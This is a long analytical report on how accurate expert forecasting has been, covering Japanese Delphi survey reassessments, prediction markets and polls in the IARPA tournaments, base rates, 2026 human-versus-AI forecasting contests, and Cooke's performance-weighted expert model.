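The share of topics fully realized fell from 28% for the 1971 survey to 10% for the 1992 survey. A loss of skill may not explain all of the fall, because the surveys also changed. The Institute for Future Engineering sorted the topics by stage: explaining a phenomenon, developing a technology, bringing it into practical use, and seeing it in widespread use. Topics about widespread use often end up as partial successes, because widespread use depends on society as well as on engineers and is hard to judge. Topics about explanation or widespread use made up 20%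 of the 1971 list and 33% of the 1992 list.

That shift can explain only a small part of the fall. Suppose that no topic about explanation or widespread use came about in full. All the full successes in the 1971 survey would then come from the other 80% of its topics, 35% of which would have succeeded. At that rate, the other 67% of the 1992 topics would give an overall success rate of about 23%, still far above the actual 10%.

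A change in difficulty may have mattered more. Experts expected about 24% of the topics in the 1971 survey to come about fairly soon, but fewer than 2% of those in the 1992 survey. Yokoo found that topics with early dates were generally more likely to come about, so a list with few of them should do worse even if the experts are just as good. The few 1992 topics that were fully realized were also ones that respondents had rated as important, whereas many of the important topics of 1971 had failed. The assessments took place over twenty years, so the assessors' standards may have changed too. The decline is therefore weak evidence about the experts' skill.

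#### Dates

The assessors did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because they often could not determine when a development had happened. A topic that the experts expected to arrive in 1985 therefore counts as a success even if it arrived in 2008. This is the most serious gap in the Japanese record for anyone who wants to know when a technology will arrive, and only individual cases offer some evidence about timing.

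In the 1997 survey, experts expected researchers to clone livestock from somatic cells (ordinary body cells) in 2015. In February 1997, just after they answered, Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a seven-month-old sheep cloned this way. Experts surveyed in 1971 had come much closer, expecting a technique for producing genetically identical laboratory animals from somatic cells by 2000. The later forecast was worse despite being made 26 years closer to the event, perhaps because two decades of slow progress had discouraged people. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide a far-sighted minority.

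Forecasts for preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, show the opposite error. In 1977, the experts expected practical techniques by 1993. In 1982, groups in medicine and life science gave 1999 and 2003. The dates were 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. The 2009–10 survey put the development of a preventive drug at 2023 and its general clinical use at 2032. For more than three decades, the experts put success about 13 to 21 years away. Each date may have been reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the experts were giving a standard interval for a hard medical problem rather than estimating how much work remained.

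Yokoo suspects a similar habit in life science as a whole, where people may assume that anything difficult must take a long time. Of 46 life-science topics that experts in 1992 had dated after 2010, the assessors considered 29 fully or partially realized by the end of 2009. Only one or two such topics had come early in each of the energy and space fields. Across the first five surveys, 20 to 30% of the topics dated later than the assessment had already been at least partially realized. Some developments should arrive early if experts' dates are as likely to be too late as too early, but 29 out of 46 is too many, unless the assessors were being generous again.

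#### Why topics failed

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction and space. The assessors attributed about 30% of the failures from the 1987 and 1992 surveys to the arrival of an alternative technology. For example, the experts of 1992 expected ISDN, a system of digital telephone lines, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary.

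These failures are less damaging than they look because the experts were better at predicting what people would want than which technology would provide it. In 1971, Japanese experts expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. Nobody had the internet in mind, but a planner who concluded from the surveys that people would shop, book and look things up over a network would have been right.

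#### The later reassessments

A newer assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001, and again found that about 70% had come about fully or partially. The institute first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent the unclear cases to a network of experts and had specialists in each field review the results. NISTEP, which had commissioned the work, followed it with its own report on how topics stood after twenty years, Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023).

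The sample was slightly skewed because it included 147 topics from the 1992 survey that earlier assessors had classed as unrealized, but left out the 1992 topics that had already succeeded. The new figure is therefore not a success rate for that survey. The effect on the total is limited. The rate for the other topics would be about 77% if all 147 had failed again, and about 67% if all of them had since succeeded. The 70% rate therefore also holds for a second, better-documented generation of surveys, though it still combines full and partial successes and does not test the forecast dates.

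#### What the lists left out

A realization rate covers only the topics a survey included, so developments the organisers failed to ask about do not lower it. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all the Japanese surveys since 1971 for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992, during an earlier wave of enthusiasm for AI. The number then fell to one in 2005 and none in 2010, and recovered to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. A keyword search misses topics that describe an application of AI without using the term. Still, the 2010 survey had no topics that mentioned AI, and it came out only two years before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins.

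Gordon and Helmer recognised this problem from the start, writing that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on dating developments that one could extrapolate from the present. The Japanese AI topics suggest a further difficulty, that organisers tend to extrapolate from whatever is in fashion when they write the list.

### Smaller panels

In 1987 the psychologist Frederick Parente asked 50 licensed professionals whether and when each of 31 scenarios would occur in cognitive rehabilitation, which helps people recover mental abilities such as memory after a brain injury. In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) checked the answers against national databases and asked 12 other professionals, most of whom had worked in the field at the time, when the remaining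 scenarios had occurred. The panel was right about whether roughly 80% of the scenarios would occur, and its dates were accurate to within one to five years.

In another study by Parente, an American panel on mental health care had a similar result, judging 14 of 18 scenarios correctly. These are the best results for any long-range Delphi study described here, and unlike the Japanese assessments, the rehabilitation review tested dates. But the researcher who ran the panel also helped to score it, and people who have spent thirty years in a field may misremember when each change took place. The panellists were also forecasting their own profession, where they could see new treatments coming and help to bring them about, an advantage that a panel on fusion or space travel doesn't have.

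Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, reached a much less favourable verdict on a 1969 Delphi study. He asked the contributors to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Their verdict is more credible because people usually have some reason to judge their own forecasts kindly. The errors were also apparent only about eight years after the survey.

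Two cases, a success in rehabilitation and a failure from 1969, are too few to establish how accurate Delphi panels usually are, especially because researchers choose which old panels to revisit. The Japanese record is more informative because its assessors checked whole surveys, including the forecasts that failed.

### Does the choice of method predict accuracy?

The reviews discussed so far cover only Delphi, so they can't show whether another method would have done better. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, compared several methods. Mullins and her colleagues extracted forecasts for ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, including the 1964 RAND study, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports. They could verify 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough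 to assess, and used 423 of these in the statistical analysis.

They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, the RAND panel's forecast of an IQ-test machine for 1990 had a window from about 1982 to 1998, and failed. The Japanese forecast of cloned livestock for 2015 would also fail, because livestock were cloned before its window opened in about 2010.

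All the methods did better than uninformed guesses. Forecasts based on trends, whether quantitative or qualitative, were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Likewise, the RAND panel's population forecasts were less accurate than simple extrapolation over their first 37 years. But forecasters extrapolate when there is a trend, as with population or food production, and turn to experts when there isn't, as with the control of gravity, so some of the advantage of trend analysis may come from easier questions. "Expert opinion" is also a broader category than Delphi, so these results don't measure the accuracy of Delphi alone.

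Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten years. The scoring rule may partly explain this surprising result, because the window for success widens from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a thirty-year one. An earlier analysis by the same company found that long-term technology forecasts were less accurate than shorter ones.

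Mullins could not build a model that predicted whether a forecast would succeed, even though she had recorded each forecast's method, time frame, subject, type of publication, place of origin and the region it concerned. If a method had a large and consistent effect on accuracy, it should have made such a model much better. Knowing that a thirty-year forecast came from experts is some reason to trust it less than one based on a good trend, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely that forecast is to come true.

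Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute made their forecasts without a Delphi panel. Their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright scored the list in 2002 and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, against fewer than half in every other field. Whether Kahn and Wiener did better than the Japanese panels depends on how one counts partial successes, since the panels' success rate is 71% with them and 18% without.

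The two records do agree on which subjects were forecast more successfully. In the Japanese surveys, forecasts about information and communications technology had a high rate of full realization, while those about transport and energy had low rates. A forecaster in the late 1960s could expect computers to keep getting cheaper, which made many applications likely, but fusion reactors and rapid transit were not improving as steadily. For these long lists of forecasts, the subject seems to have affected accuracy at least as much as whether the forecasters filled in questionnaires or wrote a book.

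### The rule that everything on the list will happen

Someone who knows nothing about technology can compete with any of these panels by predicting that every item on the list will happen. The success rate of this rule is the realization rate, which for the Japanese topics is 71% if partial successes count and 18% if they do not. For the RAND items in the table above, the rule is right on three of seven.

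The realization rate is a flawed measure of Delphi. Kishimoto and Tomizawa explain that in the Japanese surveys, the organisers settle the topics through discussion before the questionnaires establish the dates. The experts' answers therefore do not affect the rate, which would still be 71% if every respondent had answered at random.

The American panels look better by this standard, because the panellists had to say whether each scenario would occur. But 80% accuracy is impressive only if many of the scenarios failed to occur. If 25 of the 31 rehabilitation scenarios occurred, the rule of always predicting occurrence would be right 81% of the time, and the panel would have added nothing. If only 15 occurred, the rule would be right 48% of the time, and the panel would have shown real skill. Finley and Parente report a significant bias towards false positives, meaning that the panel too often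 predicted events that did not occur. The rule can make only this kind of mistake, so the panel's errors tended in the same direction. The same caveat applies to the mental health result, since the rule would also score 14 out of 18 if 14 of the scenarios had occurred.

The rule does badly when its predictions are expressed as probabilities. Giving every Japanese topic a 100% chance produces a Brier score of 0.29 if partial successes count and 0.82 if they don't. Giving every topic a 71% chance would produce scores of 0.21 and 0.43, respectively. A forecaster would want to know beforehand whether assessors would count partial successes, and the wording of many Japanese topics didn't make that clear.

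To show that the experts' answers were useful, a reviewer would need evidence that they distinguished the topics that came about from those that did not, or that their dates were more accurate than a crude rule, such as that everything takes fifteen years. Nobody has tested the dates in the Japanese surveys against such a rule. There is some evidence that respondents could distinguish the topics, since those they expected early, and those they rated as important, came about more often than the rest. But some of these distinctions take little expertise, such as seeing that a hotel booking network will arrive before a cure for cancer. It is harder to order two developments that look about equally remote. For one such pair, the 1964 automation panel expected a machine with an IQ above 150 before the electronic newspaper.

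## How does Delphi compare with prediction markets and base rates?

No prediction market ran alongside the 1964 RAND study or the early Japanese surveys, so we can't tell from their record whether traders would have done better than panellists. Researchers have since tested Delphi and markets on the same questions in a laboratory and in a European foresight project, though neither experiment could show which method forecasts better. The forecasting tournaments of the 2010s compared markets with surveys on hundreds of questions that soon resolved, but those surveys only partly resembled Delphi.

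### Ten factual questions

The laboratory experiment is the one by Graefe and Armstrong that found no significant overall difference between meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and markets. In its market groups, students traded contracts whose final value was the correct answer. One question told students that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and asked for the figure in 2000. The price started at 4.1, anyone who thought the answer was higher could buy, which raised the price, and the last price counted as the group's answer. (The correct figure was 12.4%.)

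Delphi's average error was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for prediction markets and 7.2 for meetings. Delphi was also the only method that significantly improved on the simple average of the answers the same people had given alone. The markets did slightly worse than that average on six of the ten questions, and the students rated them the hardest method to use.

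Still, questions like these are a poor test of a market. Trading can improve on an average when people hold different information. Graefe and Armstrong give the example of choosing a site for a shop, where one expert may know about property costs, another about traffic and a third about local residents. Each can profit by trading on what the others don't know, and the price comes to reflect all three. The students didn't hold different information in this way, so trading could add little to a simple average.

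The traders also had no way to give each other reasons. One question stated that 13.3% of the world's population lived in Africa in 2000 and asked for the share living in Australia and Oceania, for which the answer key gave 0.3%. The errors that *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* (Graefe, 2009) lists for each question imply that the typical market ended at about 5.5% and the typical meeting at about 2%. A student who remembers that Australia has about 20 million people can tell the others in a meeting, but can only sell in a market, where the others see the price fall without learning why.

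Graefe found that meetings were more accurate than Delphi and markets on the three questions about which students felt least confident, and less accurate on the three about which they felt most confident. He suggested that when only a few people know the answer, they may need a discussion to persuade the rest. That is plausible, but average confidence ranged only from 2.8 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so the two sets of questions differed little in how hard students seemed to find them.

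### Betting on what a panel will say

Graefe and Weinhardt (2008), in *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets*, used the kind of question that organisations commission Delphi panels to answer. In 2007, a European Commission project used a "real-time" Delphi to survey experts about the future of creative industries such as film, publishing and video games. Respondents could change their answers at any time instead of waiting for a new round. Graefe and Weinhardt ran two prediction markets alongside the survey for two weeks, one with 18 active experts and the other with 20 first-year information science students.

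Both markets covered five of the survey's 36 statements, including one that people would buy more than 20% of all books in electronic form. Each statement had four contracts, which covered it coming true by 2010, between 2011 and 2020, after 2020, or never.

The organisers could not wait until 2020 to pay the winning traders, so they valued each contract at the Delphi panel's figure, which the traders could not see. If the panel's result for a period was 25%, the contract for that period was worth 25 at the end. Traders therefore did well by guessing the panel's results. A trader who understood the future of electronic books better than the panel would have lost by acting on that knowledge.

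The experiment could therefore measure agreement between the methods but not the accuracy of either. The rank correlation between market prices and Delphi results was 0.6 for both the experts and the students. Graefe and Weinhardt concluded that markets "appear to be applicable for long-term forecasting". This is true in the limited sense that people were willing to trade on such questions and their prices looked reasonable.

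Even the agreement is not very impressive. Graefe notes that Delphi panels commonly expect a development to arrive 5 to 15 years ahead. A trader who knew this but nothing about the creative industries would have favoured 2011–2020 for every statement, which might be enough to produce a fair correlation. Each panel respondent chose a single period, and the "probability" of a period was the share of respondents who chose it. Like the interquartile range in Helmer's example, these shares measure disagreement, not uncertainty.

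The students' prices matched the panel's results about as well as the experts' prices did, much as Welty's students had matched Rescher's panel in the 1970s. Graefe found that the experts placed larger orders, especially on "later" and "never", and took this as a sign that they knew more, but any extra knowledge did not help them predict the panel's results. Some of the panel's answers can now be compared with events. For instance, 3D displays had not become the usual way to play online games by 2020. But five statements are too few to rank the two methods.

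### The intelligence tournaments

A better comparison needs many questions that resolve, and forecasters assigned to methods at random. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament of this kind from 2011 to 2015. Most questions were about geopolitics and stayed open for a few weeks or months. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. It assigned some to markets and others to "prediction polls", where they gave probabilities directly and could change them until the question closed.

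Some poll participants worked independently and others in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The table compares these arrangements with Delphi.

| Procedure | What forecasters learn from one another | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | An anonymous summary between rounds, often with written reasons | Usually the median, with equal weights |
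| Independent poll | Very little | An average, with or without weights |
| Team poll | Whatever teammates tell them, at any time | An average, with or without weights |
| Market | The price and other traders' orders | The latest price |

The team poll is the closest to Delphi. In both, people give their own estimates, hear other people's reasons and may revise without having to agree. But teammates talked to each other directly, whereas Delphi organisers control what the panel sees. Teammates also received accuracy scores as questions resolved. The independent poll is essentially the first round of a Delphi study. Like Delphi, markets give anonymous feedback, but the feedback contains no arguments.

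*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers more than 2,400 participants and 261 events from two seasons of the tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average's calibration. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

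That result is less favourable to Delphi than it first appears. A typical Delphi study weights all panellists equally, has no record of their accuracy and reports the median unadjusted. Its final step is therefore closer to the simple average, which was less accurate than the market, than to the adjusted average, which beat it.

#### The same people, asked and traded

Traders and poll respondents are different people with different information, so a gap between a market and a poll can have several causes. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed most of these causes by studying 535 people in one of the tournament's markets, who had to state how likely they thought an event was each time they placed an order. This gave one forecast from the market and one from the stated probabilities, made by the same people at the same moment, on 113 yes-or-no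 questions.

The tournament's version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the score defined earlier, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. The table shows how the stated beliefs scored as the researchers added each adjustment.

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent fifth of beliefs | 0.249 |
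| Also weighted by past accuracy and how often people updated | 0.217 |
| Also moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

The last adjustment makes sense because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. If ten people each give an event a 70% chance for different good reasons, the group has grounds to be more than 70% confident.

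The difference between the price and the adjusted beliefs could be due to chance. The average of the two was significantly better than the price alone, so the traders knew something that the price did not reflect. For Delphi, 0.249 is probably a fairer comparison than 0.283, because panellists answer at about the same time and their average therefore contains few out-of-date forecasts. The price still did better than that equal-weight average.

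#### Two kinds of market

Markets themselves vary in quality. In a *continuous double auction*, the usual design, a trade happens only when one person's offer matches another's. If few people are interested in a question, the last price may be old and tell an observer little. The economist Robin Hanson proposed an alternative, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, in which a computer program is always ready to trade. For a yes-or-no question, the program sets the price of a "yes" contract that pays $100 at

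price = 100 × e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that people have bought, and *b* determines how far each purchase moves the price. With *b* at 250, as in the tournament, someone who buys 100 "yes" shares at the start moves the price from $50 to almost $60. A single well-informed person can therefore correct the price without finding a partner.

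*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two market designs by randomly assigning more than 1,300 forecasters between them for a season of 147 questions. The market with the automatic trader was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against 0.245 for the double auction, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The double auction did worst on questions with few traders and in the early period after a question opened. The first comparison of polls and markets had used double auctions, so part of the polls' advantage was due to the weaker market design.

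With the better design, the polls' advantage was no longer significant. In the next season, Atanasov and colleagues used 136 questions to compare markets with team polls that had all the statistical adjustments. They also ran both methods with an elite group of forecasters, popularly known as "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season.

| Forecasters | Market | Adjusted team poll |
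|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Choosing elite forecasters reduced the score by about 21%, far more than the choice between a market and a poll. A simple average of the ordinary teams' forecasts scored 0.228, slightly worse than the ordinary market, while that of the elite teams' forecasts scored 0.166. Atanasov and colleagues did not randomly assign the elite forecasters to markets or polls, so the comparison between the two methods is less reliable for that group. But elite forecasters did better than ordinary ones under both methods, as expected from their earlier records.

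This is a reason for caution about choosing Delphi as organisations usually run it. They put their effort into questionnaires and feedback, and pick the panel by reputation. In the tournament, past accuracy was a much better basis than reputation for choosing forecasters, and selecting them this way mattered more than how the researchers asked them.

### Base rates

Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), draws on forecasts he had collected from political and economic specialists since the 1980s. The specialists gave probabilities to broad outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. In every field, they failed to clearly outperform crude rules that extended recent trends, let alone statistical models. Atanasov and colleagues cite the book as finding that education, experience and eminence have surprisingly little to do with accuracy.

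These specialists answered individually, so their record doesn't prove that a panel of them would also be less accurate than a crude rule. However, the RAND panel's population forecast for 2000 was less accurate than such a rule.

Prediction markets may also be only slightly more accurate than simple methods. Dana and colleagues cite a study by Goel and others in which very simple statistical models were nearly as accurate as prediction markets in several fields. Two or three variables provided nearly all the predictive power. Across thousands of American football games, betting markets had only a tiny advantage over opinion polls.

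Forecasters in Dana's data tended to overestimate how likely events were. In the first half of the time a question was open, events that the market priced at 41 to 50% happened only about a quarter of the time. Many of the questions asked whether something dramatic would occur before a deadline, such as a foreign power imposing a no-fly zone over Syria, and there are usually more ways for such events not to happen than to happen. Starting from the frequency of similar events would have given forecasters some protection against this error, which is common on important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million questions that found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

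#### Choosing the comparison

The difficulty with a base rate is deciding which past cases to count (the *reference class*). One tournament question was whether North Korea would carry out another successful nuclear test before 1 March 2014. Suppose a forecaster considered it in September 2013, with six months left. North Korea had tested devices in October 2006, May 2009 and February 2013.

Three tests in about seven years is a rate of 0.43 a year. If tests occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months is 1 − e^(−0.43 × 0.5), or about 19%. But the seven years begin with the first test, so counting it makes the rate look too high. Leaving it out reduces the chance to about 13%. The three tests were 31 and 45 months apart, and only seven months had passed since the last one, so a forecaster might go lower still. Someone who instead used the United States and the Soviet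 Union during the Cold War as the reference class would have been nearly certain of a test, because both often tested many times a year.

No formula decides between these classes. A narrower class contains fewer events, but they are more likely to be relevant. Here the superpowers are a poor comparison because they had far more material and many more designs to test. The choice among the other figures matters less, since they all imply that a test was unlikely. The next test took place in January 2016. A sensible forecaster tries several classes and, if their rates differ widely, treats the base rate as uncertain.

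Choosing a reference class therefore takes judgment, and experts can help with it. A Delphi facilitator could show panelists the candidate base rates before asking for probabilities, and ask them to explain any large departure from those rates. Their written reasons would then at least address how this case differs from past ones, which can't be learned from the records.

For a technology that has never existed, the reference class has to be something like "developments that experts once expected within 30 years". The Japanese surveys provide one, but its base rate depends heavily on what counts as success, as the gap between 18% and 71% shows.

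### Markets on distant events and catastrophes

Base rates and markets are both much less useful for questions about the distant future. Dana and colleagues found that market prices were more accurate than stated beliefs just before a question resolved, provided that trading was active, but less accurate when the outcome was months away. They cite Page and Clemen's explanation that traders don't like to tie up money for a long time for a small profit.

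This problem becomes much worse over decades. If savings earn 5% a year, 23 cents grows to about $1 in 30 years. Even a trader who is certain of an event should therefore pay only about 23 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 30 years if the event has happened by then. A price of 23 cents could mean that traders are certain of the event, or that they ignore interest and give it a 23% chance. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money that traders commit.

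When a market pays no interest, wrong prices can also persist. Suppose the true chance of an event is 2% but the "yes" contract costs 10 cents. A well-informed trader can buy "no" for 90 cents and receive 98 cents on average. If the question resolves in a month, a 9% return is attractive. Over 30 years it amounts to about 0.3% a year, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. This pushes the prices of unlikely events too high, and those of very likely events too low.

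Catastrophes create a different problem, because traders who predict them correctly may never collect. If an event would kill everyone, a "yes" contract on it is worthless to its owner whatever the probability. Lesser disasters could close the exchange or make money useless. A trader who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, but expects a usable payment in only a quarter of such disasters, should value a $1 contract at 2.5 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of four. Paying interest or improving the trading system wouldn't solve this problem.

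There is little evidence from real long-term markets to test these arguments. The Foresight Exchange, a play-money market that opened in 1994, lists claims that may take decades to resolve. Graefe describes a study of 161 of its yes-or-no claims that found a strong correlation between prices and how often the events happened, but the researchers used prices from only 30 days before the outcome was known. In about 2009, the market's price implied a 20% chance that a private tourist would land on the Moon by 2025. None did, but that doesn't show the forecast was bad, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

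Organisers can shorten the wait by paying traders according to a later panel's opinion, as in the European experiment, or by linking contracts on nearer events, but then traders are no longer betting directly on the final outcome. Delphi organisers don't have to pay anyone for being right, so they can ask a panel about 2060, or about human extinction, without needing an outcome to settle payments. That makes Delphi easier to use for such questions, but panellists won't be scored in time to learn from the results, and the tournament results give no reason to think their long-range answers would be accurate.

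### Forecasters in 2026

The standard for questions that resolve within months has changed since the tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches its professional forecasters against AI systems. It forms the two teams afterwards by combining their members' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The human team is therefore similar to a Delphi panel of skilled forecasters who receive no feedback.

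*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results of the spring 2026 contest between a team of humans and a team of the ten best AI systems. The contest used 99 questions that both teams had forecast, on subjects from company results to elections. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The equivalent score in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03.

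*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap narrowed to 0.26 points in the summer contest. Equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Adding more AI systems to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, which is further evidence that a small group of good forecasters can outperform a large, mixed one.

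Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, compares AI systems with elite human forecasters on a separate set of questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August he had changed his mind, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI.

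An organiser who wants a probability for an event next spring can therefore get one from a few good AI systems much faster than from a Delphi panel, and would need a specific reason to expect the panel to do better. A good reason would be that the panellists know things that aren't public, such as a company's unreleased test results. The 2026 contests are much less informative about an event 30 years away, because their questions resolved within months. Neither the professionals nor the AI systems have yet shown that their skill extends to forecasts decades ahead.

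## What makes an expert panel more accurate?

Few organisers of expert panels can choose members based on a season of scored forecasts, as the organisers of the intelligence tournament did. Researchers have tried to make panels more accurate by testing the experts beforehand, letting them talk to each other, training them and changing who sits on the panel.

### Weighting experts by a test

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the *classical model*, the best-known form of performance weighting. Experts answer the questions of interest and about ten test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, experts give three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, so the lowest and highest figures form a 90% range.

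Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. The three figures divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *n*ₖ of the *N* true answers fall in interval *k*, which has probability *p*ₖ, the mismatch between the expert's probabilities and the truth is

*T* = 2 × Σ *n*ₖ ln(*n*ₖ / (*N* × *p*ₖ)).

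*T* is zero when the true answers fall into the intervals in exactly the stated proportions. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Anyone can get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model adds an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question it equals Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the share of the possible values that interval *k* covers. Analysts average this score over the questions and multiply the average by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product.

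Suppose all ten test questions ask for a percentage from 0 to 100. Three experts give 50 as their middle figure every time but differ in their ranges. The true answers are 12, 30, 41, 47, 49, 52, 54, 60, 68 and 75.

| Expert | 90% range | Answers outside it | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 80 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 65% |
| B | 35 to 65 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 34% |
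| C | 45 to 55 | 6 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

Expert C's answers are nearly eight times as informative as expert A's, but six of the ten true values fell outside C's ranges, when only one should have. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, so they usually determine how much weight each expert gets.

The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Analysts usually also exclude experts whose calibration scores are below a cut-off, and choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions. A cut-off of 0.2 would give expert A all the weight.

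Averaging experts' distributions gives a different result from averaging their figures. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range and which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions produces a wide range that covers both opinions.

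### Scores on questions left out

In 44 of the first 45 studies that used the model, the weighted panel outscored an equally weighted one. But that comparison used the same questions and formula that had set the weights, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out.

Ideally, analysts would score a panel on the questions of interest, but they rarely learn the answers. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) instead used test questions with known answers, setting the experts' weights with 80% of them and scoring the panels on the rest. For a study with ten test questions, they repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing eight to set the weights and two to score the panel. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 newer studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance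 of it winning at least that many would be about one in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42.

The weighted panels won because their forecasts were more informative. On the left-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Both did well, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But the weighted panels' information score was about twice as high, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Narrower ranges may be useful to someone who has to pick a single design for a sea wall, while someone worried mainly about the worst case may prefer the wider ones.

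Other tests have been less favourable. In an early one described by Colson and Cooke, Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weighting won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng had conflicting results. Colson and Cooke object that leaving out single questions is biased against the classical model, because removing a question raises the relative weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the panel is then tested on that question. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be without the bias. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* also left out one question at a time, and found that a Bayesian way of combining the experts outscored the classical model more often than not, though by a narrower margin than it had over any other rival.

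Much of the improvement in a panel's single best guess comes simply from asking the experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues report that 48 experts estimated for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 46% larger than the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 65% larger than with performance weights. Performance weights thus reduced the error by only about a further 12%, even though they were set on the same questions used to measure the error.

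A few wild guesses can explain an average like 533. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors include so many extreme values that an average may not stabilize as the panel grows. The median is much less sensitive to extreme values.

### Why ten questions are too few

Small changes in the test can reverse the experts' weights even when their skill hasn't changed. If the ninth answer in the example had been 64 instead of 68, it would have fallen inside B's range. B's calibration score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.31 and B's weight from 34% to 61%, while A's weight would have dropped from 65% to 38%.

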